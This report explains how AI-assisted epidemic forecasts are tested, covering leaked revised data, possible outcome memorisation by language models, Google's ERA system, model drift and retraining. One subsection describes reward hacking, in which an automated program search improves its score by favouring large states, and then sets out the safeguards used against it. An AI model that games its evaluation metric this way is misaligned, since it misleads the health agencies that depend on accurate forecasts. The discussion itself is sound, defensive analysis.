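Suppose admissions in one state grow by 20% a week. At the end of week 3, staff forecast admissions for week 4 by assuming that the most recent weekly growth rate will continue. Some hospitals haven't reported yet, so the latest count is too low. The final count for week 4 is 173.

| Data used | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Forecast for week 4 | Error |
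| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they stood at the end of week 3 | 100 | 120 | 108 | 97 | 76 |
| After late reports | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 0 |

In the incomplete data, admissions seem to be falling by 10%, and the rule predicts a further fall. The same rule forecasts admissions perfectly from the corrected data.

Suppose a rival team submitted a forecast of 130 at the time, using the incomplete data, and missed by 43. If someone tests the rule a year later on corrected data, its error is 0 and it beats the rival. In real time, it would have missed by 76 and lost. Although the test withheld the count for week 4, it leaked later information through the corrected count for week 3, which includes reports that arrived after the forecast was due.

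For a self-adaptive system, this leak adds to the advantage of learning from cleaner outcomes, and the two can compound over a season.

Real-time forecasters have to account for reports that haven't arrived yet. They can add a nowcasting step, which estimates what the latest count will be once all the reports are in. Schienle (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, describes a German project that combined its forecasting models with nowcasts because every indicator was subject to later revision. The nowcasts mostly performed well, but some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. A test on corrected data leaves out this step and any errors it would have introduced.

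A retrospective test should rebuild each week's data from saved snapshots. Bracher and Funk point out that archives of old snapshots exist, yet studies that use past forecasting challenges regularly fail to reconstruct what was known at the time. Many researchers only mention their use of corrected data as a limitation, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

### Language models that may know the outcome

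Even if a test uses only the counts available at the time, a large language model can bring in later information, because its training text may include news reports, datasets and scientific papers about the weeks it has to forecast.

In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (2026), researchers gave an August 2025 version of GPT-5 eight weekly figures for hospitalised COVID-19 patients in a county and had it predict the next one. If the target week came before the end of the model's training data, an accurate answer could reflect forecasting skill, memory of the outcome or both. The researchers ran every forecast three times to see how much the answers varied. These repeated runs can't detect memory, because a model could give the same accurate answer each time through either skill or memory.

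Removing dates and place names makes it harder for a language model to recall an outcome. It also removes information that a forecaster would have, and the model may still recognise a distinctive wave such as Omicron. It is safer to test the model only on weeks after its training data end. That period shrinks whenever a vendor switches to a newer model, because the newer model's training data may include weeks that were previously safe to use.

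The same problem can arise when the language model writes forecasting software instead of making forecasts itself. If its training data include the approximate peak of a winter wave, the model could write a program whose assumptions fit that winter.

### How ERA writes forecasting programs

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, present Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system from Google that combines a language model with tree search. People give it a task, some data and a score to improve. ERA then repeats a loop:

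1. The language model receives the task, an earlier program and sometimes a research idea, and rewrites the program.
2. ERA runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and calculates its score.
3. The new program becomes a branch of the one it came from, so the attempts form a tree.
4. A search rule chooses which program to rewrite next. It favours programs with good scores but also tries less explored branches.

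The tree lets ERA return to an earlier program when a series of changes stops helping. On 16 data-science competitions, this worked much better than asking the language model for 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best.

ERA can take research ideas from the user, scientific papers or a search engine. For COVID-19, Google's researchers gave it short public descriptions of eight models that other teams had entered in CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The hub collects forecasts on a fixed schedule and in a standard format. ERA's versions beat six of the originals. The two versions that did worse lacked outside data that the originals had used.

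The researchers also had a language model study pairs of methods and write instructions for combining them. In *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a forecaster at the University of Virginia explains that one successful hybrid joined a renewal equation, which describes how current infections produce new ones, to a statistical model that adapts quickly to recent trends. In total, 14 of ERA's models had a lower WIS than the CDC ensemble, but some could have done well by luck because there were many candidates and only one season.

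For the main comparison, the researchers ran ERA from scratch for each forecasting period in 2024–25. It could train on data going back to August 2020, and it used the six weeks before each period to choose a program. That program then forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, an 11% improvement.

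The split between past and future was sound, since ERA never chose a program using the weeks it then had to forecast. But the study used the data available on May 1, 2025, after hospitals had had months to correct their winter counts, while the teams behind the CDC ensemble had worked with the figures available each week. The paper acknowledges that it ignored possible differences in the data available on each forecast date. The Virginia forecaster was cautious about the result in September 2025 because models that had looked strong on past data had often failed in real time.

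### Where the 11% came from

Bracher and Funk obtained Google's forecasts and checked whether ERA's advantage depended on how much the data were later revised. They grouped the forecasts by the size of the revision to the last count available when each forecast was due. In this table, a relative WIS below 1 means that ERA beat the CDC ensemble.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
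| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the counts barely changed, ERA and the ensemble were level. ERA's largest advantage came where the ensemble had worked with the worst data.

The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference in WIS. In these nine cases, ERA's average WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. A single forecast date, December 28, 2024, accounted for 28% of the total difference. Reporting is especially unreliable over the holidays, so Bracher and Funk would expect corrected data to help most then.

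Aygün and colleagues had argued that the improvement came from better prediction in a variety of conditions, not from a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information can explain virtually all of it. The pattern strongly supports them, but it is less clear in the middle of the table, where ERA was 8% better when the last count changed by 1–5% and slightly less far ahead when it changed by 5–10%. This grouping would miss any changes to earlier counts in the same series. States with reliable reporting may also be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons.

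When Bracher and Funk grouped the same forecasts by the number of admissions added or removed, the remaining advantage looked smaller. The relative WIS was 0.98 across all cases with a revision of at most ten admissions, compared with 0.94 across all those with a revision of at most 10%. Rerunning ERA on the original weekly snapshots would test this more directly than either grouping.

Even then, the language model might have learned something useful about the season from its training data if those data extended into the winter of 2024–25, even where the counts never changed. Bracher and Funk nevertheless call a tie with the CDC ensemble impressive. The ensemble combines the work of many specialist teams, whereas ERA's programs came from an automated search.

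### Forecasting the 2025–26 season in real time

Google then entered a revised version of the system in CDC's live challenges. According to Bracher and Funk, the new version combined several programs into an ensemble, while the earlier one had selected a single program for each period. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists the flu entry, "Google_SAI-FluEns", among the contributing models.

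Google Research (2026) describes weekly flu forecasts for every state, up to four weeks ahead, starting in November 2025. Google also joined CDC's year-round COVID-19 challenge and its new RSV challenge late in 2025. Google submitted each forecast before the outcome occurred. The system therefore had to use the same incomplete counts as other forecasters, and its language model could not have had access to the results.

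Martinson and colleagues report that the new ensemble consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. The RSV result is interesting because the system had little past data to learn from. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, published season averages up to May, in which Google's forecasts were the most accurate for each virus. Bracher and Funk accept that the system ranked first in real time. They see no conflict with their reanalysis, because Google had changed the method substantially and a model's relative performance can vary a lot between seasons.

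These results are far stronger evidence than the 11%, but they weren't entirely independent. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, consulted on Google's project and co-wrote the paper with Martinson. There was no public leaderboard for RSV in April, so Google Research relied on its own analysis. However, Google couldn't change its forecasts after submitting them, and CDC later evaluated the flu forecasts itself.

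#### Keeping the search from gaming the score

A system that tries thousands of programs will find ways to improve its score that its designers never wanted, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. With the plain weighted interval score (WIS), a program could do this by concentrating on large states. Suppose a change reduces the average error in California from 500 admissions to 450 but raises it in Wyoming from 5 to 15. The average of the two errors falls from 252.5 to 232.5, so the search would keep the change even though Wyoming's error tripled.

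Martinson and colleagues found that optimising a score on the log scale prevented reward hacking in their experiments. On that scale, Wyoming's much larger percentage error in the example would outweigh California's small improvement. The researchers also added an automated judge to check that programs follow the scientific theory they are supposed to implement. Without this check, a program meant to model how infections spread could end up doing simple curve-fitting if that scored better. The judge makes it easier to trust that a program works as described, but a program can follow a theory and still forecast badly.

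The evidence for both safeguards comes from controlled experiments comparing versions of the system on past data. The live season tested only the complete system, so it can't show how much either safeguard contributed.

#### How much work remained for people

Martinson and colleagues call the system autonomous, which is accurate for writing, testing and improving the forecasting programs, the work that usually takes modelling teams the most time. People still define the problem and choose the measure of success, and the experiments on reward hacking show how much depends on that measure. If people choose a score that ignores small states, the search will still optimise for that score.

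Google's forecasting project also had five named leaders, including Reich, who has years of experience with these challenges. A health department that ran the same software without such a team might not get the same results. It would need someone to notice, for example, when a data feed breaks or hospitals change how they count admissions.

### CDC's evaluation of the flu season

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on September 30, covers forecasts from November 22, 2025, to May 20, 2026, for every state, Washington DC and the whole country. Thirty-four teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and CDC ranked 39 of them. A model had to submit at least 75% of the possible forecasts to be ranked, which stops a team from improving its average by skipping most of the difficult weeks.

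On the same day, Shamsi (2026), one of the forecasting project's leaders, announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first. CDC's own ensemble, which the agency uses in its public messages about flu, came seventh. It was one of only 12 of the 39 models that consistently beat a baseline in every jurisdiction. The baseline simply carries forward the previous week's count.

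The ensemble included Google's forecasts. One good model has little influence on a median of dozens of forecasts, so a department that sees only the ensemble gets little benefit from the best model. To rely on that model instead, the department would need to know in advance which one would be best.

The ensemble did worst when flu activity changed quickly. National admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. Both the 50% and 95% intervals missed the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. A 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty, but these misses clustered when hospitals most needed accurate forecasts.

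This wasn't unusual. In 2023–24, the FluSight intervals had their lowest coverage on December 30, when the season peaked. In Germany in 2024–25, Schienle found that many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For example, they predicted that severe respiratory infections in hospitals would start to decline in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. Google's first place is based on an average over the whole season, so it doesn't show how well its model predicted the turning points.

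### What one season can settle

The 2025–26 results show that an AI system can write forecasting programs that compete with the best human teams under real conditions. Google submitted the forecasts before the outcomes existed, so leaked data can't explain the result. It's much harder to say whether the same system will win again.

Model rankings change a lot from year to year. InfluPaint was 9th of 17 models in the 2022–23 flu season, 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and, on plain WIS, 1st of 36 in 2024–25. Its developers kept improving it, which probably explains some of the final jump, but an agency that chose its forecasts by the previous year's ranking would have passed over InfluPaint in its best season. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently best.

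CDC's ensemble has been steadier. It was the second most accurate model in 2021–22 and the fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, and it was among the top performers in every year of the ten-year review. A department that wants a dependable forecast may reasonably prefer it to the most accurate model from the latest season. However, the German ensemble, though among the best forecasts, didn't consistently beat its individual members.

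One season also provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Twenty-six weeks in 52 places gives about 1,350 combinations, but they all belong to one national flu season. A model that happens to suit an early, steep wave will do well in many states at once, while a late season, or one with two peaks, could favour a different model. If a system keeps changing, next winter's version will also differ from the one that performed best.

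A low WIS does not mean that a forecast led to better decisions. One way to connect forecasts to decisions is a cost-loss model, as in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026). In its basic form, a planner can pay a cost C now to avoid a loss L if a surge arrives. If the probability of a surge is p, paying makes sense when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

Suppose extra nurses cost $200,000 and a surge without them would cost a hospital $1 million. The hospital should hire them if the chance of a surge is above 20%. If a better model raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, its score may improve, but the hospital still hires nobody, so the better forecast saves nothing. If the estimate rises from 18% to 23%, the hospital hires the nurses. Assuming 23% is correct, it spends $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $230,000, so the better forecast is worth $30,000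 on average.

A forecast's value also depends on timing. An excellent forecast in March doesn't help a hospital that had to book its nurses by mid-December, although a season's average counts the March and December forecasts equally. A forecast can help only if someone is able and willing to act on it, which the accuracy rankings don't measure.

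## How drift arises and when retraining helps

A model that does well in one flu season can do badly in the next even if nobody changes it, because conditions no longer match the data it learned from. Researchers call this drift. Retraining is one remedy, but some kinds of drift need only a small correction to the model's output, and others do no harm.

### Kinds of drift

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) how common the outcome is, and P(Y given X) how likely the outcome is for particular inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three standard kinds of drift in these terms. The last row of the table adds changes in measurement, which can look like any of the three.

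| Kind of drift | What changes | Public health example | Visible without labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes, but P(Y given X) does not | Young families move into a county. People of any given age and health have the same risk as before. | Yes |
| Label shift | P(Y) changes, but P(X given Y) does not | Flu season begins. More clinic patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. | Partly. More patients have a fever, but another virus could also cause that. |
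| Concept shift | P(Y given X) changes | A milder variant spreads, so the same number of infections leads to fewer hospital admissions. | Not if the inputs look the same |
| Change in measurement | The way people record X or Y | A state starts counting every hospital patient who tests positive for flu, including those admitted for something else. | Often for inputs, but not for outcomes |

The definitions overlap, because a change in prevalence also changes what a given set of symptoms means. By Bayes' theorem:

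odds of Y given X = (P(X given Y = 1) / P(X given Y = 0)) × odds of Y

Suppose a patient's symptoms are four times as common in people with flu as in people without it. When 5% of clinic patients have flu, this patient's chance of having it is 17%. When 20% have flu, the chance is 50%, but a model trained when 5% had flu would still give 17%. Every patient's odds have gone up by the same factor, 4.75, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Adding log 4.75, the θ₀ of logistic recalibration, to every patient's logit would correct all the probabilities. If a new variant caused different symptoms, the ranking itself could be wrong, and adding the same number to every logit would not fix it.

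Epidemics often combine these changes. An epidemic changes how many people have a disease, and mutations and partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

Changing the definition of the outcome can immediately lower a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, and weaker results under other definitions. A hospital that switched definitions might conclude that its model had decayed, even though the patients and predictions had not changed.

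### Checking the inputs

Inputs arrive immediately, while labels can take months, so many monitoring systems compare recent inputs with older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time by measuring the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many variables together. Another method trains a second model to tell old patients from new ones. If it can't do better than chance, the two groups look alike.

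All these methods need enough data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on X-rays and found that their success depended heavily on sample size. Detecting a change in the data also doesn't establish whether performance has fallen. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend one test for whether the data have changed and a separate one for whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount.

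In a Toronto study, a change in how often doctors ordered routine tests made a model's predictions less accurate, while a switch to a more sensitive test did no harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the study's detector found no shift. At another hospital, there was a change in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. The detector flagged both changes, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

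Input checks can also miss a problem that can be found only with outcome labels. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model tested on 152 later patients. The outcome rate and all six inputs showed no significant change, and the AUROC was still 0.88. But the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.58, so the predicted risks were too extreme. The sample was small, but the slope's entire 95% confidence interval, 0.45 to 0.79, was well below 1.

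### Control charts

Once labels arrive, staff can track a model's errors directly. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would look unremarkable on their own. *Standardization of case definition and development of early-warning model* uses one to detect rises in respiratory infections, and the same formula works for a model's errors:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ − kσ)

Xₜ is this week's error, and μ and σ are its usual average and standard deviation. The constant k sets how much error above μ to ignore, and the chart signals an alarm when Cₜ reaches hσ.

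Suppose a forecast misses by 20 admissions on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and staff choose k = 0.5 and h = 4. Each week the chart adds the error minus 22.5 to a running total, and it sounds an alarm when the total reaches 20. If drift raises the error to 28 every week, the total goes 5.5, 11, 16.5, 22, and the alarm sounds in the fourth week. A simpler rule that sounds an alarm only when a single week's error reaches 35, three standard deviations above average, would never detect this drift.

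*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* adapts the CUSUM chart for use without labels. It estimates how often an imaging tool should report each finding from patient characteristics such as age and sex. The chart then tests whether the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved. This is quick, but a faulty tool can trigger the same alarm as a real rise in disease that those characteristics don't explain.

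### The problem with checking every week

Suppose the imaginary health department tests its model every week at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model is stable and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

A department that retrained after every alarm would almost certainly retrain at least once a year because of a false alarm. Successive checks often share data, which lowers this probability somewhat. The department could use a threshold of 5%/52, or about 0.1%, for each weekly check. That would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% but make real decay harder to detect.

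Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that allows for continuous checking. It raises an alarm when:

Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate, ε is the increase staff will tolerate, and Lₜ is a lower confidence bound on the average error since monitoring began. The method calculates Lₜ so that it is very likely to hold at every moment, however often staff check it. They can therefore check daily and still keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm below, say, 5%. The test also works when labels arrive late or in batches. It measures only the error, so by design it ignores harmless changes.

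But averaging the error rate over the whole monitoring period can hide a late rise. Suppose U is 12% and ε is 5 percentage points, so the alarm requires an average above 17%. If the model has an error rate of 10% for 100 weeks and then 25%, the average takes another 88 weeks to pass 17%, even ignoring statistical uncertainty. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Engineers judge such a system by how long it runs on average before a false alarm.

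*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) treats monitoring as a series of bets. For each outcome, the software records where it fell in the predicted range, such as at the 90th percentile. If calibration is stable, each new position is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. Before each outcome, the software uses past results to bet on where it will rank. While calibration is stable, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, and the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 5%, so the software raises an alarm at 20.

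Farran tested this on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. The method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them. Four common detectors, on their default settings, did so in more than 90%. Another, ADWIN, had a false-alarm rate of only 0.9% and detected a sudden change after 27 outcomes on average, compared with 77 for Farran's method, but it has no guarantee over unlimited time. (Neither does EpiEvolve's drift trigger.)

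At one national forecast a week, collecting 77 outcomes would take about a year and a half. Counting 50 states separately would be faster, but the guarantee assumes independent outcomes, and states in the same wave aren't independent. Farran's method also reacts to any change in calibration, including an improvement, so a successful update to a self-adaptive system could set off the alarm.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

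Even a single planned check can take months to produce an answer. Suppose a surveillance tool should detect 90% of true cases, and an agency wants to know if this has fallen to 80%. It plans a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large. The approximate number of cases it needs is:

n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.80, this gives (0.830/0.1)² ≈ 69 cases. Only confirmed cases count, because people without the disease provide no information about sensitivity. At five cases a week, the agency needs 14 weeks to collect them. If the label delay is a month, the total is about 18 weeks. Detecting a smaller fall, to 85%, would take about 253 cases, or almost a year.

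The agency must also find the cases that the tool missed, or the measured sensitivity will be too high. Treatment can distort the labels too. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that a successful tool can look wrong because doctors prevent the outcomes it predicts.

If the tool updates weekly, those 14 weeks cover 14 versions, and the result is an average over all of them.

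### What happens to models that nobody updates

Some of the best evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that estimates a veteran's chance of dying or going to hospital within 90 days. They applied the original formula, trained on 2016 data, to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans.

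Performance didn't change significantly before the pandemic. But between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk veterans who later had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, although the AUROC was stable. Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to the outcome becoming less common and to changes in inputs such as hospital use and telehealth.

The published rates suggest that the share of flagged veterans who had the outcome fell almost entirely because the outcome became less common. The score found high-risk veterans about as well as before. It always flags about the top 10% of veterans, and in both years this group included about 48% of those who had the outcome. But the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the 9.99% of veterans flagged include 48.4% of cases, the share of flagged veterans with the outcome is 0.484 × 3.76/9.99 = 18.2% at the old rate and 14.4% at the new one.

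The VA uses the score to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and the decline still made this measure a less reliable sign of whether the sickest patients were getting care. Among high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share who neither died nor went to hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% between the 2018 and 2020 scores.

The change was more serious in Perth, Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. Its model estimates each child's chance of admission on arrival. Adding up these chances for a day gives the number of beds the hospital should need. The study tested the model on five years of past data with different retraining schedules.

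| Retraining schedule | Mean AUROC | Mean daily error in beds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Without retraining, the daily error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799. Most of the deterioration came after January 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia. By then, a second model could distinguish new visits from those in the first year with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

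More frequent retraining usually helped, but retraining every six months worked better than every three, and every two years worked better than every year. The timing of updates probably matters as well as their number, because one update soon after a major change may help more than several before it. Performance was still uneven with weekly retraining, and the worst quarter was in mid-2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day.

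Drift also affects models built for public health surveys. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss that researchers trained on a 2016 US health survey and then left unchanged. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had dropped to 79% of the number predicted. An agency using the model to plan dental services would have overestimated cases by about 27%. On a different national survey, there were 35% more cases than the model predicted.

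Other models have held up better. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used records from intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 factors had associations with death that differed significantly between periods. But when the researchers tested a model on later patients, it still ranked their risk well and its calibration slope stayed near 1. The error was limited to the overall level of risk, partly because changes in individual factors tended to cancel out.

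*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports stable performance for a warning system in live use on hospital wards, though the last eight months of results, up to September 2025, come from an informal extension of the study. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery fell modestly in live use. Some of that drop may have occurred because the original data included outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients.

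*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found decay in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper warns against treating this figure as the proportion of pathology tools that will decay. The health studies suggest that ranking often lasts longer than calibration.

### Choosing a response

Leaving a model unchanged makes sense if the inputs have changed but the errors haven't, or if the problem is likely to reverse soon. In one of the two test periods in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of online advertising, three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many on Wednesday. A correction based on Monday's data would have made Wednesday's predictions worse. Health data usually change more slowly, but weekends, holidays and reporting delays can produce similar swings.

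Recalibration suits models that still rank patients well but predict the wrong level of risk, as in Silesia. It adjusts few parameters, so it needs little data. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested it on 1.7 million VA operations. They trained models of death, readmission and pneumonia on 2013 data, then recalibrated each one over the next ten years whenever a detector found that its calibration had worsened. The death model needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

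These corrections stabilised calibration for death and pneumonia but didn't restore accuracy. For readmission they restored both, but sensitivity fell below its original level. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3%, which would tend to lower the corrected risks, but the threshold for classifying a patient as high-risk stayed at 8.8%. Fewer patients would then reach it, which probably explains the lower sensitivity. Anyone who recalibrates a model should therefore check its thresholds too.

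The benefits also differed between groups. Recalibrating the pneumonia model helped men more than women, probably because men made up 91% of the patients. Accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved it for both groups but did not close the gap.

Recalibration can't help if the ranking is wrong or if people use only the ranking. The VA's score is a percentile, so raising or lowering everyone's risk together would flag the same veterans. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, models trained before changes in staffing and skills had an AUROC of 0.32–0.38 afterwards, which is worse than chance. They tended to give higher scores to callers who were less likely to hang up. Models trained on later data had an AUROC of 0.72–0.77. Adding operational data to one of the older models raised its AUROC to 0.715, so part of the problem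 was missing information.

Refitting is the better response to a lasting change of this kind because it can learn a new relation between inputs and outcomes, but it needs more data and can introduce new errors. Williams and colleagues didn't test recalibration on its own. It might have provided much of the benefit of retraining, since their unchanged model's calibration worsened much more than its ranking.

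Going back to an earlier version (rollback) makes sense after a bad update or a data fault, because the earlier version predates the problem. It won't help if real-world conditions have changed, since the earlier version will be even more out of date than the current one. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends having a rollback plan for every update. The advice is sensible, but it isn't based on an experiment comparing rollback with other responses.

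An agency may need to suspend a tool if errors could cause harm before anyone can fix them. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that staff temporarily turned off after it produced 43% more alerts early in the pandemic. Suspension is safer when there is a reasonable substitute. A health department could fall back on CDC's ensemble, but a small clinic might have nothing comparable.

### How often to retrain

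The Perth results strongly support frequent retraining. Monthly updates kept the average error close to the weekly level, and a full refit required little computation, taking about five minutes on four powerful chips. The researchers called monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly, but their test only failed to find a significant difference, which doesn't show that the two are equivalent. Still, a difference of 0.16 beds a day would hardly matter to a hospital.

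Subasri and colleagues found that updating in response to drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Their best results came from allowing an update every 120 days and training on the latest 60 days of data. They report that this improved the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The general finding may be right, but that number isn't a safe basis for a retraining policy.

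Frequent retraining can be harmful when a model learns from temporary conditions that are about to end. Suppose a lockdown lasts eight weeks and keeps many people away from hospital. A readmission model refits every week on the latest eight weeks of labelled data, and labels take four weeks to arrive. When the lockdown ends, half of the training data still come from before it. Four weeks later, all of the data come from the lockdown, so the model is best adapted to lockdown conditions after they have ended. A longer training window would reduce this problem but make the model slower to learn from a lasting change.

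A data fault is worse because there is no real change to learn. If a quarter of hospitals drop out of a reporting feed, admissions can appear to fall by about 25%. A model refitted to these figures will predict too few patients, and it may flag a surge when the missing hospitals start reporting again. Staff should repair the data before deciding whether to change the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise recommends finding the cause of a problem before retraining. Guan and colleagues warn that even updates on correct data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at tasks it used to do well, such as recognising rare conditions.

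Williams and colleagues suggest retraining whenever the bed error passes a set limit, with monthly retraining as a possible minimum. That might suit their hospital, which sees about 187 children a day and learns quickly whether each one needs a bed. It collects more than 5,000 labels a month for checking a new version. An agency with five confirmed cases a week collects about 20 a month, far fewer than the 69 it would need to detect even a ten-point fall in sensitivity. If that agency retrained monthly, it would replace each version long before it had enough cases to tell whether that version worked.

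## Separating a better model from an easier test

When a system updates, the agency using it needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Their test scores are comparable only if both versions were tested on the same cases. If the agency uses one set of cases for every version, developers may end up tuning the model to those cases. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that this kind of overfitting makes results look too good. The cases also become less like current patients over time. If the agency collects new cases for each version instead, the scores alone can't show whether the model improved or the cases were easier.

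Burgon and colleagues propose running the old version on the new cases as well, and the new version on the old ones.

### Learning and potential

Let Mᵥ be the new version and Dᵥ its test data, and let Mᵥ₋₁ and Dᵥ₋₁ be the previous version and its test data. As before, S(M|D) is the score of model M on data D. Burgon and colleagues define:

learning = S(Mᵥ|Dᵥ) − S(Mᵥ₋₁|Dᵥ)

potential = S(Mᵥ₋₁|Dᵥ₋₁) − S(Mᵥ₋₁|Dᵥ)

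Learning is how much better the new version does than the old one on the same new cases. Potential is how far the old version's score falls when it moves from the old cases to the new ones. When potential is subtracted from learning, S(Mᵥ₋₁|Dᵥ) cancels out, leaving the change that an agency would normally see:

learning − potential = S(Mᵥ|Dᵥ) − S(Mᵥ₋₁|Dᵥ₋₁)

Suppose the old version scores 0.80 on the old data and 0.70 on the new data, and the new version scores 0.78 on the new data. Potential is 0.10, learning is 0.08, and the observed change is −0.02. An agency that saw only the 0.80 and the 0.78 might reject the update, even though the old version would score 0.70 on the new data.

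Similarly, EpiEvolve's accuracy was almost 19 percentage points lower under the BA.5 variant than under BA.1, but the accuracy of the version that never updated fell by 28 points. The benefit of updating therefore grew from 3.8 points to 13.2.

A model's scores can rise because the cases get easier, even if the model hasn't improved. *MedEvoEval* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI doctors worked through 500 patient records, either with a memory of earlier cases or with memory retrieval turned off. Both groups scored higher on records 201 to 300, where the mix of cases was different. The doctors without memory couldn't draw on earlier cases, so the new mix probably explains their higher scores and at least part of the other group's rise.

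A good update can improve a model by more than the "potential", and sometimes no update can improve it by that much, so the name is slightly misleading in suggesting a limit on how much a model can learn. For example, if a clinic's new X-ray machine produces blurry images, the old version's score will fall, but retraining can't restore the missing detail.

It therefore helps to find out why the old version's score fell. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a fixed model's average error into two parts:

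E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

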